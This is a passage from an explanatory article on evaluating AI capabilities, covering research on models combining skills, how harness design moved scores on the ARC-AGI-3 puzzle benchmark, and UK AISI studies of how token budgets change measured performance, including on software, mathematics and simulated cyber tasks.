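| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | not run |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | not run | not run |

Qwen-14B-Chat, which beat LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on standard tests of knowledge, programming and school mathematics, scored only 16% at k = 2. Scores depend heavily on the grader, though. GPT-4 scored 63% at k = 5 instead of 36% when LLaMA-2-70B-Chat was the grader.

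Yu and colleagues also argued that GPT-4 could not have memorized all its successful answers. Let pₛ be the average share of sentences that show a given skill, pₜ the average share that concern a given topic, and L the number of sentences in the training text. If skills and topics occur independently, a given combination of k skills and one topic appears about pₛᵏ × pₜ × L times. When this number is below 1, it is an upper limit on the share of combinations that appear in the text. For the RedPajama dataset, excluding the 17 most common skills, the researchers estimated that pₛ is at most 0.0144, pₜ at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. They compared this limit with GPT-4's scores under stricter rules that excluded the common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name.

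| k | Largest share that training could have shown | GPT-4's full marks, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | no limit (the formula gives 4.7) | 48% |
| 5 | 7% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 8% |

At k = 4, GPT-4 could in principle have seen every combination. At k = 5, the margin is small compared with the standard error, which is at least three points because the researchers tested at most 100 combinations. The evidence is much stronger at k = 6. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, but even if the data contained ten times as many sentences as RedPajama, the limit would rise only to 1%, well below 8%. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs.

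### When every part works and the whole fails

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported contrary evidence in *Faith and Fate*. GPT-4 got just 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, although the task needs only one-digit products, sums and carrying. After the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models matched fragments of calculations they had seen instead of learning the procedure, and that early errors made the later steps wrong.

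Today's models have moved far beyond this, and with a code interpreter they don't need to multiply by hand. But models still sometimes solve every part of a problem and fail the whole. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), for example, tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions, such as the capital of Hamlet's country. When asked about each step separately, the models answered 19 or 20 questions correctly, but they answered only 11 to 14 of the combined questions correctly. Errors on the separate steps were too few to explain the gap. The models often gave the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" instead of "Copenhagen".

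Larger models had similar trouble when the steps were of different kinds. On *AgentCoMa* (2025), whose questions combine a common-sense step with an arithmetic step, models averaged 51%, with an average gap of 29% between the separate steps and the combination. The gap was just as large for models trained to reason at length. Missing facts are not the main cause. In one experiment in *Composition Collapse* (2026), where the prompt supplied the facts, models answered all the sub-questions correctly in only 21.8% of cases, and in 88.9% of those they still got the main question wrong.

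In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied where models fail on 354 mathematics problems. A stronger model divided each problem into steps with known answers. Six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters then tried each step alone. They also tried the whole problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with the steps and their answers. In 33–48% of problems, depending on the model, it solved every tested step at least once in eight attempts but failed the whole problem all eight times at every level of help.

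These percentages don't apply to mathematics in general, because the researchers picked problems that one small model failed without help, although it could solve each tested step on its own. A review also traced 22–29% of the failures to grading, which left 24–37% of problems as failures, and some lists of steps omitted a necessary one. Wang and colleagues gave a different 8-billion-parameter model all the intermediate answers for 18 problems that they had judged to be real failures of composition, and it solved 16 of them at least once. The failure on one of the other two is hard to attribute to anything else. The model solved both steps in all eight attempts but failed the full problem all eight times even when given both answers, while gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, solved it in six of eight attempts with the same help. Real failures of composition do happen, but this study can't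 be used to estimate how often.

Sometimes the model spends too little effort on each part. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated tasks in one prompt, using only tasks that the model had solved in all three attempts when given alone. With ten science questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5 scored about 7 percentage points lower. The open models they measured wrote less reasoning for each task as the number of tasks k grew, typically in proportion to k to the power −0.54. At that rate, each of ten tasks gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Performance fell most on tasks that needed long reasoning. Because the tasks were unrelated, the loss could not come from errors in passing results between them, and a harness that gave each task its own call would avoid it.

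Models can score very low on long problems even if combining skills does no harm. *LongCoT* is a benchmark of 2,500 problems, each made up of many connected steps that leading models can manage individually. The best models scored under 10% at its release, with GPT 5.2 at 9.8%. Developers have since replaced those models, but small errors still add up over many steps, as in the Towers of Hanoi. At 99% accuracy per step, the product rule predicts success on a 230-step problem only about 10% of the time. Voting on each step can raise such a score even if the model gets no better at combining skills.

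### Can training teach a model to combine skills?

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model anything new or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already produce. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 functions that change a string of letters. Names like func_16 gave no hint of what the functions did.

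One function removes repeated neighboring letters, and another adds a reversed copy of the text to the end. Applied to "hello" in that order, they give "helo" and then "helooleh". In the opposite order, they give "helloolleh" and then "heloleh". A model that knows both functions must therefore also work out which to apply first, then apply the other to the result.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, first learned every function separately. The researchers then trained copies of it further in different ways and tested them on functions left out of this second stage. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised single-function accuracy to about 90%. The product rule would then predict 81% for two nested functions, but the model stayed below 25%, and close to zero for three or more. Reinforcement learning on pairs brought accuracy on pairs to 64%. It also raised accuracy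 on three nested functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although training never included more than two. Training a copy to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs helped much less. Its accuracy reached 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on three functions.

Before training on pairs, the model's errors also came mostly from ignoring one of the functions or misreading how they were nested. Afterwards, its most common error was getting a single function wrong. The ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. Training on nested string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown.

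On problems with five nested functions, the gap between the model trained with reinforcement learning and the earlier model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If the training had only brought out answers the earlier model could already give, enough attempts should have closed the gap. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar result with artificial grammar rules. Asking a model the same question many times can therefore miss abilities that a fairly small amount of further training would produce.

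Practice on separate skills seldom has this effect. *OMEGA* (2025) reported that models trained separately on two mathematics skills often scored above 69% on each, but usually failed problems that needed both. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to insert and delete items in simple data structures, such as lists and search trees. Practice on long sequences of operations also improved performance on single operations, but practice on single operations barely improved performance on long sequences. They attribute this to early errors, which corrupt every later step, and to intermediate states that arise in long sequences but never in single-step practice. The gap was widest on tasks that split into branches and merged them again. On these tasks, models trained only on single operations performed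 them almost perfectly, but their scores on whole tasks quickly fell to near zero as the problems grew.

Researchers still disagree about how much practice a model needs at combining skills, and at what stage of training. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts had no effect unless the model had first imitated solutions to two-part problems. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to strengthen. Llama could sometimes solve two nested functions, whereas a model that starts with longer chains may never succeed. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems linked in pairs and reported gains on chains of three, from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

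The arrangement of skills matters as well as how many are combined, so a model that can combine four skills in one arrangement may fail with the same four in another. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on the arithmetic game Countdown and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The models learned to produce trees with shapes they had not seen in training, but they mastered balanced trees before lopsided ones and remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes.

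### Combinations across systems

Software outside the model can also combine the model's skills. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. On its own, the model learned the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. Inside the harness from *Recursive Language Models*, its results on the long tasks rose along with those on the short ones. The harness breaks a long task into calls that look like ones the model already handles, so only the task as a whole is new. This works when short and long tasks can be divided in the same way. Training the model in the harness to find documents with similar writing styles also made it better at finding similar mathematics problems.

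A specialist program can take over the combining step. In *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026), a language model judges whether each clause of a written policy applies to a message, and a logic solver works out the verdict from those judgments. The paper defines a *compositional gap* as the model's accuracy when it gives the verdict itself, minus the accuracy when the solver combines the model's judgments. Because the judgments are the same in both cases, the gap measures only the effect of how they are combined.

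The same reasoning applies to a general model that operates scientific software, such as a weather simulator. Tests of the simulator usually assume that an expert prepares the inputs and reads the results, and tests of the model may not include the simulator. The pair can do worse than either test suggests if the model enters the wrong units or accepts a result outside the simulator's reliable range. The pair can also let someone without an expert's training get useful forecasts that they couldn't get from either part alone. The developers of the two parts may never have tested them together, since one part may be years older than the other. Twenty general models and 500 specialist programs make 10,000 possible pairs, and each new model adds 500 more.

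## How far can a score move when only the software around the model changes?

Connecting a model to a specialist program changes both its tools and its tasks, so a cleaner measurement keeps the model and tasks the same and changes only the harness. Several groups came close to this in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games. Leading models scored under 1% when the benchmark launched in March. In September, one OpenAI model played the same hidden games in two harnesses and scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

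### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games that the foundation made for a benchmark. The foundation builds tests of how well AI systems learn new skills. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or selects a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The games contain no words or numbers, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

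Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, the *semi-private* set, to test commercial models, and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition. It deliberately made the public games easier, and they don't cover all the mechanics in the hidden ones.

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. For each level, the foundation takes the middle performer among the people who completed it. If that person needed h actions and the agent needed a, then

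level score = (h/a)²,

with a small bonus for beating the human. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. Suppose an agent finishes level 1 in as many actions as the human, level 2 in twice as many and level 3 in four times as many, and never finishes level 4. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/16)/15, or about 11%. At human speed, the same three levels would have earned 40%. An agent that needs more than five times the human number of actions on a level has to stop.

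Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for an hour or run a thousand simulations between moves without losing points.

### A deliberately plain harness

The official harness had no tools. Its prompt was five short sentences telling the model that it was playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The foundation wanted to measure the model's general ability, not the skill of engineers who prepared software for these particular games.

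An early experiment supported this choice. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that models could read the grids well enough, and that gains from specially built harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three the researchers had worked on, so these results suggest more that the gains carry over to some unseen games than that they carry over to none.

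At launch, Opus 4.6 led the official ranking with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok-4.20 with 0.10%. Two newer models scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games by these two models and attributed the failures to the models themselves. They noticed what a key did but didn't infer a rule from it, or they mistook a game for a familiar one such as Tetris. Sometimes they finished a level without understanding why. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept a version of this theory in the second level, where it no longer worked, and never recovered.

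The harness also affected the launch scores. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5%, reported that GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only an action, such as "ACTION1". Only the reply carried over, so these models kept no notes. The foundation changed the prompt. Missing notes can't fully explain the launch scores, though, because the foundation saw this only in GPT and Gemini models, and Opus 4.6 had scored just 0.50%.

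### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI found these scores hard to believe because the model had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to how the official harness handled the model's memory.

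Before each reply, Sol writes reasoning that users don't see. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. Suppose that on move 12 it worked out that a key rotates a block and planned the next four moves. On move 13, it could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plan, unless it had included the plan in its reply.

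The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only 42 grids. In a long game, the model lost the record of its early experiments as well as the reasoning behind them.

OpenAI ran the games again with two settings it uses in its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and the other is *compaction*, Codex's method of summarizing long conversations. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI published a score only for the two settings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

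A score can triple with less than a threefold gain in efficiency, because the formula squares the ratio of human actions to the model's. If Sol had completed every level at one steady pace, a score of 13.3% would mean it took 2.7 times as many actions as humans, and 38.3% would mean 1.6 times as many. Some of Sol's actual gain came from finishing more levels. In one game where no leading model had passed the first level in the official harness, Sol completed all six. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48%. People fall short of 100% because the baseline for each level includes only those who completed it.

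### Writing a program of the game

Other groups went further and let models write and run code. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, present a harness called Schema, in which the model first decides which patches of color are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them, and tests the program against the moves it has already made. When the predictions match, it uses the program to plan its next moves, then makes them in the real game. If the game does something unexpected, the model revises the program.

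For example, a model might write a rule that a key moves the blue square one cell to the right. The rule predicts the first five moves correctly, but on the sixth the square stays where it is, next to a gray cell. The model adds to the rule that gray cells block movement and checks the revised rule against all six moves. It can then search for a route around the gray cells without making moves in the real game.

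This suits the scoring unusually well because a wrong guess in the program doesn't affect the score, while a wrong move in the game lowers it by the square of the ratio. The gain would probably be smaller on a test that also penalized computing or time.

Schema scored 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 98.98% with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for Sol in a harness called NOOA, which also gives the agent a memory and tells it to write an executable model of each game. Including those from OpenAI's experiment, Sol has four results on the same 25 games.

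| Harness | What it gives GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Recent grids, past moves and its own visible notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its private reasoning, and summaries of long conversations | 38.3% |
| NOOA | Memory, code, and instructions to program each game | 85.1% |
| Schema | Code, instructions to program each game, and a second run of games that went badly | 95.35% |

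Letting the model keep its earlier work raised the score by about 25 points. The next increase, from 38.3% to 85.1%, also involved code and a method for using it. The four runs differed in other ways, including how much computing they used, so the table gives only a rough idea of how much each addition contributed. The model still mattered a great deal, as GPT-5.5 reached 50.2% in NOOA, 35 points below Sol.

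A harness can succeed without requiring a program of the game. The chipmaker NVIDIA used AVO, an agent it had built to speed up code for graphics chips. AVO keeps its findings in a persistent memory, and a supervisor steps in when the agent is stuck or going in circles. NVIDIA connected it to the games without adding a special layer to model them. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, AVO scored 100% and completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions. VISTA, a harness with a different design, completed the same levels with the same model in 7,542 actions.

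Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that saves every grid to a log and gives the model basic tools to search files, including that log, and run commands. The harness didn't prescribe a method, and Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games, or about 29 per game. Strands Agents calls this the same minimal harness that developers use every day, but its published code also contains tools and a file format for playing these games.

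It is hard to tell which parts of such harnesses produce the gains. Rodionov (2026) concedes this about his own earlier agent in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. The agent wrote a program that modeled each game, simplified the program at set intervals and checked that it reproduced past moves exactly. Because the agent combined all three ideas, its score could not show which of them had worked.

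### Why the near-perfect scores need care

These near-perfect scores all come from the 25 public games. To show how little such a score can mean, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. None of the teams above did that, but a designer who can look at the games can unintentionally tune a harness to them. The public games also seem to be easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the non-public games in the official harness.

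AVO's result often appears next to the roughly 30% that Opus 5 scored in the foundation's own testing. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the two runs used different reasoning settings and test setups. The games probably differed too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's 30.2% with Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games, so Opus 5's score probably comes from those games as well. If so, some of the 70-point difference came from switching to easier games. NOOA's comparison is better in this respect, since both of its figures for Sol come from the public set.

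A rule about reruns also raises Schema's scores. Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, repeated those that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Suppose an agent scores 100 on a game half the time and 60 the other half, for a true average of 80. Under this rule, each 60 leads to a second run, and the better of the two results averages 80. The reported average is then 90, although the agent hasn't improved. The second runs also used more capable setups. Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8, and Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort instead of a lower one, so 98.98% isn't the score of any single model.

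The foundation's competition has since tested agents on hidden games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another team's agent, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It used an open model, compressed to run on one graphics card for nine hours without internet access. The agent saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that remained available when its context window filled up. The result suggests that this way of working isn't limited to large commercial models. But Frieder's team also trained the model on recorded runs, and he credits many choices together instead of any single component, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

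### One model, two harnesses, hidden games

The best evidence comes from the foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI released it in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation ran the model on the semi-private games in two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. In the *Standard harness*, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* uses the same two features that OpenAI had switched on for Sol.

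| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The effort setting moved the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness, but by about three in the adapter. The value of extra reasoning depended on whether the harness kept that reasoning. However, the adapter scores are so close to 100% that they would hide any differences that might appear on harder games.

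Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. The foundation doesn't explain this, but one possible reason is that the harness keeps the model's visible replies and discards its private reasoning. With no private reasoning, the model would have to do its thinking in the replies, where it is kept. At low effort, some of that thinking would be private and therefore lost. Testing this would require comparing the notes from the two sets of runs.

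The adapter also cut the cost of the full test at maximum effort from $26,098 in the Standard harness to $17,332. The foundation compared 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, including public games. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

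OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9%, which news reports compared with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a difference of about 55 points. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by another 37 points. The "not the model" in Constantin's title therefore overstates the case. Sol had reached only 38.3% with the same two features and easier games, so the harness alone would not have brought it near 99.9%.

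Newer models have narrowed the gap only a little. In November, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relayed the foundation's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with an adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher in the Standard harness, with 79% according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and 81.2% according to Faisal in the foundation's December results.

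### Did the harness add ability, or did the plain one remove it?

For OpenAI's two settings, "remove" is the better description. The adapter gives the model no rules, hints or tools, only what the model itself produced a few moves earlier. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning left in the conversation and runs them that way in its products, so the official harness tested them under conditions they had not been trained for. Sol also wrote far less with the two settings, when it would have written more if they had raised its score through extra work. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

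The foundation defends the Standard harness on two grounds. The harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down, which the foundation believes a future general AI should be able to do. It is also the same for every company's model, while adapters differ between companies. Outsiders also can't read the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's adapter carries over.

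The scores give the first argument some support. Within eight months, the best score in the plain harness rose from under 1% to about 80%, so the harness doesn't make the games impossible. Astra's notes were dense with coordinates, rules and unfinished plans, written in a shorthand it made up for each game. Writing notes good enough to continue from is a useful skill, and a model in the Standard harness is in much the same position as an agent that has to pick up someone else's half-finished project from a few files. But this skill is narrower than learning an unfamiliar game, and treating Astra's 62.7% as a measure of learning would have badly underestimated its ability to learn.

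OpenAI argues that testers should run models as customers do. It advises them to use its newer programming interface, keep the model's reasoning and turn on compaction. OpenAI has an interest in this advice, which favors its products and raises its scores, but the advice is still good for anyone who wants to know what a ChatGPT or Codex user can get from the model. It is less useful for predicting what happens when a developer connects the model through generic software that drops the reasoning. OpenAI says it has seen reasoning dropped this way in other public tests too.

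Code tools are different because they add something to the model. The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. The foundation treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is reasonable for a comparison with people, but a measure of effective capability should include the tools, because most people who use a model for serious work can give it a code interpreter. Astra also wrote these programs itself, so the result doesn't depend on a designer who already knew the maze.

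The line between model and harness may shift. At launch, the foundation predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would move into the developers' own products. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and became part of OpenAI's o1 model. Retained reasoning and compaction are already settings in OpenAI's interface. Even the official test could not fully separate model from harness, because a company may run its own tools behind the interface, where testers can't see them.

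After testing Astra, the foundation decided to publish both scores, with the harness named. The choice of harness affects how models rank. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the Standard harness, more than 30 points behind Fable 5.2, but 97.5% with a provider adapter. The Standard scores therefore don't show which model plays better in its own developer's software. That comparison would also need a score for Fable 5.2 with its own adapter.

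## How much ability does a limit on computing hide?

A test can also hide an ability by stopping the model before it has finished. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent had to build simulations under a limit of 115,000 output tokens. It repeatedly reached the limit before writing anything, and passed 1 of 48 runs. With the limit doubled, it passed 32 of 62. The energy used per solved task fell at least eightfold, because a run that stops just short of an answer uses a lot of energy without solving the task.

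One pass in 48 looks like inability, so *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) records runs that hit the limit separately from wrong answers. Medical statisticians do the same with patients who are still alive when a study ends, because they know how long those patients have survived so far but not how long they will live.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A user can use extra computing *serially*, on one longer attempt, or *in parallel*, on several separate ones. A longer attempt gives the model time to check its work and fix mistakes. Separate attempts each start from scratch, so a bad early decision in one doesn't affect the others.

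Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and 50 attempts give 92%. The expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, so at $10 per attempt it is $200.

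But 50 such attempts contain 2.5 right answers on average and 47.5 wrong ones, so the user must be able to tell them apart. This is easy when the answer is a program that has to pass a set of tests, and hard when it is a medical opinion. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents, cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. Without an automatic check, the gains from voting on the answer leveled off after several hundred attempts. Checks can also make mistakes, and one that accepts 1% of wrong answers has about a 39% chance of accepting at least one of 50 wrong answers.

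Attempts by the same model are rarely independent. Suppose a model averages 5% per attempt on a set of tasks. If it has a 5% chance on every task and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts at each will solve about 92% of the tasks. If it has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the others, 50 attempts will solve about half. If it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, repeating the attempts adds nothing. A tester who knows only the 5% average can't tell these cases apart.

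### What the UK institute found

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the broadest study of token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarizes it, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The study tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one simple harness. The tasks came from five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro contain software tasks, FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many academic fields, and HealthBench scores answers to medical conversations against doctors' criteria.

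Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The harness summarized long conversations and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half the attempts, it told the model whether each answer was right. It usually stopped a model that gave the same answer three times in a row. The study also used earlier results from 71 short hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens each, and from one long simulated attack, with up to 100 million tokens.

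The researchers recorded when each long run first produced its best answer and used this to work out what a smaller budget would have shown, instead of running every budget separately. METR cautions that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget in advance. The power electronics experiment offers a little reassurance, because the agent passed all four runs when the prompt still stated the old limit but the harness enforced the doubled one.

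McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual published budget for each benchmark with their own much larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
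| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the software benchmarks seem to conflict with AISI's summary, which reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%, and mathematics and academic scores by about 22%. These are apparently relative increases (a rise from 50 to 61 is 22%), since neither the mathematics nor the academic benchmark gained more than 12 points. That explains part of the discrepancy, but the starting points also differ. Terminal-Bench limits time instead of tokens, and 7.3 million tokens corresponds to its longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks stop far earlier and the usual limits probably hide more than 1.3 points.

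Readers often can't work out which case applies. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 didn't give a token limit.

Models made large gains on the hacking exercises at high budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the score, and newer models gained more than older ones. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Almost anyone could afford the larger budget that revealed these abilities, although a tester who repeats many tasks many times would pay much more.

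The long simulated attack, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps that end with the theft of data from a company's protected database. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models started with access to it, so these results don't show that the models could break into a defended company.

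### How much of the gain could a user collect?

McFadyen and colleagues' study counts a task as solved if any answer in a run was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25 points when the harness gave the model feedback on whether it was right, but only 9 when it didn't. A person with a real research question has nobody to provide that feedback. A programmer can run tests, and an attacker can see whether an attack worked, so more of the measured gain is available to them.

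The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each got a tenth of the budget. Splitting the budget raised the share of solved questions on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. The attempts were far from independent, since ten independent attempts with only a 20% chance each would have reached 89%. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, splitting added 3 to 6 points and helped only near the largest budgets, because each attempt needed a lot of computing to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. Three did slightly worse on FrontierMath with a split budget, although the study used only 12 of its problems.

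HealthBench had the largest gain from splitting, from 50% to 78%, but grading errors probably account for some of it. The model that graded the answers often gave higher or lower grades than two stronger graders did. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but taking the best of ten grades favors those that are too high by luck. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) identifies the same bias in results that use the maximum of several noisy runs.

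### Why a limit stops the longest tasks first

On a longer task, an agent has to read more files, run more commands and recover from more mistakes. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. The number of tokens grew roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

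Suppose every model needs 500,000 tokens for each hour a task would take a person. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would then stop any model before it finishes a task that would take a person more than five hours.

| Model | Longest task without a limit | Longest task with 2.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| B, released a year later | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| C, released after B | 40 hours | 5 hours |

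The limit doesn't affect A, but it makes B look five times as capable as A when it is 20 times as capable. The length of task that models can manage doubled every 2.8 months between A and B, but the limited test shows a doubling every 5.2 months, then no progress between B and C. The test also favors models that use fewer tokens. A model that needs half as many tokens per hour of work would score 10 hours and beat C, even if it failed at every longer task.

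In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks that take humans more than eight hours on every attempt under a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. But Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the limit, so the time a task takes a human doesn't determine how many tokens a model needs.

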